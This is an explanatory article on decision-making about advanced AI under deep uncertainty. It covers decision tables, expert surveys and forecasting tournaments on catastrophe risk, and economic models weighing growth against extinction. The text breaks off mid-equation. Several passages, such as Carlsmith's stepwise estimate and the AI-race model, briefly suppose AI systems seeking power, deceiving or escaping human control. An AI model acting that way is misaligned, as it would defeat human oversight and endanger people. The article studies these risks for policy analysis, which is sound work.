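# Deciding about advanced AI under deep uncertainty: estimates, worst-case rules, waiting and ethical frameworks

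## What deep uncertainty is and how a decision can be justified without knowing its outcome

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how people should choose when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or what those outcomes are worth. The field draws on economics, philosophy and engineering, and much of its work concerns long-range problems such as climate change, water supply and defence. Advanced AI now poses the same kind of problem, because governments and companies must decide how fast to develop it although nobody can say how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

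Some people think an ethical framework, an explicit set of principles about which acts are permissible or best, can settle what to do. Others think the sensible course is to wait. Whether either approach can justify an action with an unknown outcome depends on exactly what the parties do not know and on what counts as a justification.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. The rows list the available acts, the columns list the states the world might be in, and each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. Helgeson (2018) uses roulette as an example in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. The acts are the bets, the states are the slots where the ball can land, and a bet on thirteen wins in only one column. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing a row, given the acts, states and values.

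*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) represents a decision problem with a set C of acts, a set S of states, and a function w(c, s) that gives the welfare from act c in state s. One state, s\*, is the true one. The decision maker wants to choose the act that maximizes w(c, s\*) but does not know s\*.

The table below shows the AI problem in this form, and later sections return to it. Its made-up numbers rate outcomes on an arbitrary scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (the best case) and are not estimates of the real size of any benefit or danger.

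| Act | State A: AI is safe by default | State B: AI is safe only with extra work | State C: AI is unsafe whatever anyone does in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 80 | 70 | 5 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Proceed means developing AI as fast as possible. In state A this brings the full benefits early. In state B it ends in catastrophe because nobody did the safety work in time, and in state C because no amount of work would have been enough. Slow gives up some of the benefit to gain time. The extra time greatly improves the outcome in B but adds little more than a few good years in C, which is why Slow has a value of only 5 there. Halt gives up most of the benefit and yields 30 in every state. Proceed is the best act in A, Slow in B and Halt in C, so the table alone does not settle the choice.

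The columns describe technical facts about how hard AI is to make safe, which stay the same whichever row people choose. This follows a standard piece of advice, noted by Helgeson, to choose states that do not depend on the acts, either causally or in their probabilities. Columns reading "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would go against this advice, because proceeding may itself change which one comes true. The table would then give no reason to proceed, even though proceeding would look at least as good as halting in both columns. It would look that way because a catastrophe is equally bad either way, and a world that escapes one is richer with advanced AI than without it.

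The choice of which columns to include can also rule out an act before anyone applies a decision rule. If column C is deleted, Halt does worse than Slow in both remaining columns, scoring 30 against 80 in one and 30 against 70 in the other. Slow then "dominates" Halt, and nobody needs a probability to reject a dominated act. Dominitz and Manski explain that a decision maker who lists too few states rejects acts that deserve consideration, while one who lists too many keeps acts that do not. They concede that the obvious advice, to list the "realistic" states, is too vague to apply. In the AI case, people who disagree about whether state C is a real possibility are also disagreeing about whether Halt deserves discussion at all.

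### Risk, uncertainty, deep uncertainty and unawareness

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses cannot tell which ones will burn, but it can predict roughly how many, and so can convert the losses into a fixed cost. Under uncertainty, nobody can form such a group because the situation is too unusual. The founder of a new kind of business has an opinion about its chances but no record of earlier cases to check it against.

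Knight thought, however, that the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no practical difference to someone who will face only one case of its kind, because that person turns an opinion into a rough probability and treats it like any other. Researchers who put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe do much the same, but their numbers differ widely, and they have no set of past cases that could show whose number is better.

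Terms vary between authors. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows a common usage in which "ambiguity" means the probabilities are unknown but knowable in principle, while "uncertainty" means the situation is ill-defined and people cannot know the future states or their consequences.

Deep uncertainty is a broader notion than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, defined it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of these:

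- the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
- the value of the different possible outcomes.

Each item corresponds to a different part of the table. A dispute about models is about the columns and the cells, such as whether slowing down would get the safety work done, which the 70 depends on. A dispute about probabilities is about how much weight to give each column. A dispute about values is about whether 30 is a fair figure for a world that has stopped developing AI.

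The phrase "do not know, or cannot agree" covers two different situations. In the first, nobody knows what to expect. In the second, each person is confident but they disagree, so the group has no shared probability to base a decision on. More information may help in the first situation, but it may do little when people interpret the same information through opposing models, as seems to happen in much of the public argument about AI.

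*The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UN's climate panel has increasingly used the idea over twenty-five years, partly to include findings that matter for policy but in which scientists have lower confidence.

Unawareness goes further. It means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or grasping them only coarsely. Knight already allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgement. The standard table leaves such events out, because in it every listed state counts as possible and every unlisted state as impossible. For this reason the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, called its domain a "small world". *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that Savage thought it "ridiculous" to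 apply the theory outside such worlds.

One can add a fourth column headed "none of the above", but its cells are hard to fill in because nobody can rate an outcome that nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski propose setting upper and lower limits on how good or bad the outcomes in that column could be. This makes the problem manageable, but someone still has to justify the limits.

### Why advanced AI fits the definition

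Experts disagree about the models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 specialists, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically as AI speeds up AI research. The report describes a similar split among economists. Some expect modest effects on employment and others a large fall in wages and jobs, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people do.

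There are no past cases to rely on either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes the uncertainty to missing historical data, large gaps in risk analysis and outside researchers' limited access to the systems. It also cites a problem specific to AI, that developers can explain little of how a model's abilities arise. They build the model with an automatic process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, rather than assembling it from parts they understand one by one. Testing reduces this uncertainty only partly, because a model's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour in use (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, 2026).

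As for values, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes futures ranging from radical abundance to human extinction. A single total for each future doesn't show whether the gains go mainly to the wealthy, or whether one generation gets the benefits while another bears the harms. Jackson describes these questions as central to many debates on AI policy. Two people could agree on every probability in the running table and still disagree about Halt. For example, someone with an illness that AI-designed drugs might cure could rate a halted world far below 30.

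People have some knowledge to work with, including test results, incident records and a good deal of evidence about how current systems fail. Knight described ordinary life similarly, as action on partial knowledge. But people cannot tell from partial knowledge of present systems which column of the table is true.

### Justification before and after the event

A choice can be justified in two senses. It is justified ex ante (Latin for "from before") if it was a good choice given what the decision maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. It is justified ex post ("from after") if it turned out well. Choices are often justified in one sense but not the other.

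A doctor who cannot be sure that a patient is ill may have to choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients with a certain small growth, 10 die under surveillance because the growth is a cancer that the check-ups catch too late, while immediate surgery on all 1,000 would kill 30. A doctor recommends surveillance, and the patient turns out to be one of the 10. The decision was still sound given what the doctor knew. A second doctor misreads a scan, operates for a condition the patient does not have, and by chance removes an early cancer. That decision was bad even though the patient lives. A hospital that judged doctors by single outcomes would rate the second doctor above the first, who made the better decision.

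The ex ante standard does not excuse ignorance that the decision-maker could have avoided. A doctor who never ordered a scan cannot defend that decision by saying that nobody knew what it would show, and the same applies to an AI company that skips a feasible test.

The first doctor can defend the decision with the records of 1,000 earlier patients. Those records supplied the probabilities, and they also let others check the policy over time, since surveillance loses fewer lives across many patients. A decision about advanced AI has no such records to supply probabilities and no long run of similar cases to check the policy against. If the world proceeds and state A is true, it gains 100, but this success will not show that proceeding was reasonable. If the world halts, people may never learn which state was true.

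An ex ante defence must then rest on something other than frequencies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines what understanding is sufficient for a well-made decision, with the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as one case. It concludes that people can ground their claims about a system directly in evidence when uncertainty is low, but when it is high they first have to ground the theories and useful simplifications they use to reach those claims. The running table is one such simplification, so a verdict drawn from it is no better supported than its columns and numbers, however good the decision rule.

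### Three meanings of waiting

People who recommend waiting may want to delay the act, delay the judgement, or leave the default in place, meaning whatever happens if nobody decides anything. A doctor delays the act by postponing surgery and booking another scan in three months, and delays the judgement by saying it is too early to tell whether the patient is ill. If the patient never comes back, the default is that the growth takes its course untreated.

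The running table lets people compare the drawbacks and benefits of Slow and Halt, which both delay the act, but it has no row for delaying the judgement. A minister may be right that it is too soon to know whether AI is dangerous, but if companies keep building in the meantime, the policy in force is close to Proceed. Régis and colleagues make the same point, arguing that uncertainty does not remove the need for policy decisions. They cite figures for the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, where the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

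Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs in which the first policy option was "no action", which meant keeping the existing system as it was. The planners examined this option in the same way as options that involved building something. They wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year, and they worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the existing system below that level.

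The rules already in force determine which row is the default. If companies may build unless a regulator forbids it, a regulator who cannot decide leaves Proceed in place, whereas if companies need a licence first, the same indecision leaves Halt in place. Anyone who proposes waiting therefore still has to say which act should continue in the meantime. Waiting until the evidence is clear may also mean acting too late, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026.

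### The test for a procedure

Later sections assess each way of deciding on whether it picks an act and whether the person who follows it can defend the reason for that choice to someone who disagrees.

The first part is harder to pass than it sounds. Helgeson observes that applied methods for deep uncertainty often have no discernible decision rule. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents this as a virtue, since the aim is to help people find compromise strategies, not to tell them what to do. A method may be useful because it exposes a bad option or suggests a new one, but a government that has used it must still take one of the options in the table.

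The second part matters because the parties to a decision about AI start from different models, probabilities and values. A coin toss picks an act without giving a reason for it. "Proceed, because AI is safe by default" is a reason only for people who already believe in state A. To justify a choice to people who disagree, a defender must either start from something they accept or show that the choice holds up even if they are right. Someone who favours Slow can tell an optimist that it gives up only 20 points in state A and gains 70 in state B. They would need a different argument for a critic who believes in state C, where Slow yields 5 and Halt yields 30.

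## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe

Someone who believes in state A and someone who believes in state C could try to settle their argument by estimating how likely each state is. There are no past cases to count, so researchers collect people's credences, which are their degrees of belief in a claim, given as probabilities. They do this through surveys, forecasting tournaments and structured debates, or they build up an estimate by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. The estimates range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two, partly because the questions differ.

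### Surveys and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public expect from AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026. The institute defined a global AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and asked how likely this was in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Optimists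 and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a catastrophe.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues obtained much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. That average fell to 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

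In the LEAP survey, by contrast, the median expert gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. This estimate is probably lower mainly because LEAP set a higher threshold for catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Adding up the 18 risks would not give an overall chance, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

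The best-known older figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures, so an accurate news report could leave readers with quite different impressions depending on which number it used.

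The estimate also depends on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the same question. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, most of whom did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If others declined for the same reason, the published median is too high. But researchers with no interest in the subject may also have ignored the invitation, and nobody knows what they would have answered.

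### Tournaments and structured debate

In a tournament, forecasters can argue with each other and later check some of their answers. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term risks.

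The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the LEAP survey's definition, was about 2%. Individual answers varied far more than the medians did. The middle 90% of non-zero estimates for human extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The groups also differed in background. About 42% of the specialists had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

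The Forecasting Research Institute later held a longer debate between people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the debate, which had 22 participants in two groups. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Their disagreement seems to depend mostly on broad assumptions about how the world works, which no single result would overturn.

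### Multiplying conditional steps

Another approach is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for the period up to 2070:

- People become able to build AI that is highly capable and can plan towards goals: 65%.
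- They have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build unsafe ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
- This loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

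This method lets two people find out which step they disagree about. However, small changes to several steps can greatly change the result. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points brings the result to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third step deserves 40% or 50%. The estimate also covers only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out, for example, a terrorist using AI to make a weapon.

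The LEAP figures allow a simpler calculation of this kind. Suppose someone accepts both medians, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. Their overall chance of catastrophe is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If they instead give rapid progress a 75% chance, the result doubles to 8%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on beliefs about the speed of AI progress, a subject on which forecasters have a track record.

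### How accurate the forecasters have been

The organisers of the 2022 tournament can now check 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI questions, the specialists gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

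Newer forecasts have run into the same problem. In April 2026 LEAP asked how long the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos model put the record at 3.1 hours.

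In 2022 forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that continued existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is some reason to prefer a panel's figure to a famous individual's.

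None of this shows whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on the 38 questions with beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. Someone can be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether it will kill people, because that also depends on how AI systems behave and how governments respond.

Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it asked them to complete the phrase "1 in ...", the median was 1 in 15 million. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and a percentage scale may steer them towards whole numbers. Wording affects experts' answers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*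 (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a survey in which researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about "full automation of labor" or about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

Better questions and more practice might reduce these errors, but they would not let anyone score the long-range forecasts in time. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. If the catastrophe happens, it will be too late to use the result. If it doesn't, the result will barely distinguish the forecasters, because both thought there would probably be no catastrophe. Someone who had thought them equally credible should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to about 48%, since 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) is 0.476. There will be only one outcome to check, whereas weather forecasters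 make thousands of forecasts and can be scored on whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they give a 10% chance.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Surveys usually ask about broad categories of disaster, so respondents may picture different events or overlook some. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose having one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be.

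Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers that cover terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for insurers to look up which insured properties and workers lie in the caesium's path.

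In the AI version, an agency would write a story about a possible disaster and send it to the underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the resulting loss. The agency would combine these with estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publish the story and the new total, and then start on another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. Such a story also helps identify ways to intervene, such as watching for suspicious requests to the AI system or monitoring laboratory supplies.

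If λ is the expected number of such events per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. With made-up figures of one event per hundred years and $200 billion per event, that is $2 billion a year. Let π be the chance that an analyst who doesn't use the method thinks of the scenario anyway. On average, this analyst's total is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, or $1.5 billion a year if π is 25%.

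This calculation assumes the underwriters' estimate is correct. If they greatly overestimate a scenario's probability, the analyst who never thought of it may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the teams will prevent this, because underwriters who had no part in writing a frightening story can more easily judge it very unlikely. But they admit that there is no "reality check" for an imagined catastrophe.

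The terrorism exercise offers limited support on this point because insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, and much less is known about how often one would happen. Underwriters can count the buildings near a street corner in Atlanta, but they have no similar way to estimate how often AI will help someone poison a subway. The proposal is therefore more useful for identifying possible disasters and estimating their size than for estimating their probability. People will also fail to imagine some disasters, and a long list of priced scenarios could make them overconfident that they have thought of everything.

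### What a figure of 10% can carry

A 10% risk estimate means little without a stated event, time period and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date given, while Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The risk could be much lower than Williams's figure if governments acted, so an overall estimate would also depend on how likely they are to act.

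People sometimes drop such conditions when they use the numbers in an argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superhuman AI, cites a finding that 38% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and notes that this assumes someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Omitting that condition would overstate the researchers' fears about AI in general.

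The running table needs separate probabilities for states B and C, which even a carefully worded estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe does not provide. Suppose everyone agrees that Proceed has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. That 10% is the combined probability of B and C. If B accounts for nearly all of it, extra safety work would remove most of the danger, which favours Slow. If C accounts for nearly all of it, Slow would prevent very little, and only Halt would help. Most surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, but not which of these states would produce it.

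There is still a good case for using numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has an objective probability of AI doom but argues that experts' subjective estimates are important for setting priorities. A minister who approves fast development but refuses to name a probability is still acting as if the risk were acceptably low. If the minister says "1%", critics can ask where the number came from and whether the government tolerates a 1% chance of disaster elsewhere. Rough numbers are also enough for some decisions. For example, a cheap safety test may be worth requiring whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

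The opposing worry is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Saeri and colleagues report their 21.5% with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how uncertain the panel's average is, but a casual reader may think it very probably contains the true risk. The interval would also be narrow if a large group of experts all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise beliefs. They add that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", but warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The wording of a questionnaire could therefore determine whether a law required action at that threshold.

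Publishing the exact question and the full range of answers would make people less likely to give the estimates too much authority, and would give critics more to examine than a minister's private hunch would. The minister would still not know whether to believe the group that estimated 20% or the group that estimated 0.12%.

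## Choosing by expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected-value rule is to pick the act with the highest expected value. Anyone who has settled on a probability of catastrophe can use the rule to reach a decision. But two ministers can apply it correctly and still make opposite choices if one trusts the forecasters who put the risk at 0.12% and the other trusts those who put it at 20%.

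### The argument from consistent preferences

An insurer that covers thousands of houses can choose by expected value because its average result will be close to that value. Decisions about advanced AI don't include enough similar cases for results to average out this way, so the main argument for applying the rule to them is that anyone with consistent preferences already chooses as if they were following it.

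In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
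- Independence: a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of Y.

They proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical scale, which economists call utility. Savage later extended the result to situations where nobody supplies the probabilities, showing that preferences that meet a similar set of axioms imply a set of credences as well as a utility scale.

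The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them can be led into choices they themselves consider bad. Someone who prefers Proceed to Slow, Slow to Halt and Halt to Proceed would pay a small fee for each swap, and after three swaps would have the option they started with and less money.

Completeness is harder to defend under deep uncertainty, because a person may be unable to say whether a world that halts AI development is better or worse than a particular gamble on AI. Some philosophers also reject independence, because they think it reasonable to give the worst outcomes extra weight. Even accepting all the axioms doesn't settle which credences to hold, since someone certain that AI is safe and someone certain that it will kill everyone can both be consistent.

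The continuity axiom gives the numbers in the running table a definite meaning. Halt's value of 30 means that a halted world is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best case and a 70% chance of catastrophe. Many people would find that gamble appalling. Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe to reach the best case should rate Halt at 95.

### Running the rule on the table

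With credences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in states A, B and C, the expected value of Slow is 0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.05 × 5 = 75.75. The table below gives the results for three sets of credences.

| Credences in A, B and C | Proceed | Slow | Halt | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 90 | 75.75 | 30 | Proceed |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50 | 62 | 30 | Slow |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 10 | 19 | 30 | Halt |

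Each act has the highest expected value under one set of credences, although the values of the outcomes never change. The rule always yields a choice, but its user can defend that choice only to people with roughly the same credences.

People can disagree about the probabilities and still choose the same act. If B and C are equally likely, Slow has the highest expected value for every credence in A below about 65%. Someone who gives A a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% would therefore both choose Slow, and could stop arguing about the probability. A disagreement matters only when the people's credences are different enough to make different acts best.

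The values matter as much as the credences. In the first row, Proceed has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe but still has clearly the highest expected value. It would rank first however that 10% was divided between B and C, because Slow loses 18 points of expected value in state A and can gain at most 7 in state B. But if Halt were worth 95 instead of 30, it would have a higher expected value than Proceed, 95 to 90.

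Models of rival countries use the same kind of calculation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each state compares the potential loss from a superintelligence that escapes human control with its expected payoff from the race. Above a certain level of risk, pausing becomes the best response even for a purely selfish state. The model sets the risk of catastrophe at 15%, partly based on how many surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, though turning that count into a single probability requires a further judgement.

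### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the first of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk if a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% ÷ 1% = 10. For an average American today, the ratio is about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

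How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. Jones measures this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling.

With γ at 1, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With γ at 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, which is below six, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but with γ at 1, moving from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

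The second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, first if AI only makes people richer and then if it also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
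| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1% risk of death in Jones's model. If death counts as 0, a year of an average American's life today scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a year with infinite wealth scores 7. Someone who could keep today's life or gamble it for infinite wealth would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of the same gain without the gamble, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

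Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. A ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life, which can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction. Giving the future more weight can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and much less discounting, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only increases wealth, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

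These cutoffs can replace the invented value of Halt in the running table. A cutoff of 4.9% means that life without AI is worth 95.1% of life with successful AI, so Halt scores about 95. A cutoff of 29% gives Halt a score of 71. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, Proceed scores 90, so Halt is the better choice under the first cutoff and Proceed is better under the second. So two people who agree about the risk could disagree about the decision because only one of them expects AI to cure diseases.

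Jones presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter, not as a verdict on whether to stop AI. The evidence for γ is also weak where it matters most, because economists can study how people save and insure themselves at ordinary incomes, but nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

### Spending to reduce the risk

A government might accept that companies will develop advanced AI and ask only how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million), more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

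That does not mean the country should spend the whole amount, because the spending might not work. Jones's simplest formula multiplies three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending: 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current size
- the risk: 1%
- the value of a person's remaining life, divided by yearly consumption: about 180, from $10 million ÷ $56,000.

The ratio of safety spending to consumption is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its output on safety. The calculation places no value on future generations.

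A fuller version assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a death risk of about 0.3%.

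Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce that risk averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

This result is stronger than one based on a single set of credences because it holds across many combinations of inputs, but it still depends on the ranges used for those inputs. With the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% and Jones's other main assumptions, the best level of spending is zero, even if all of that risk falls within the next decade. The figure for effectiveness is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction.

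### Bostrom's 97% threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures outcomes in years of life for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. At that risk, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

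If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

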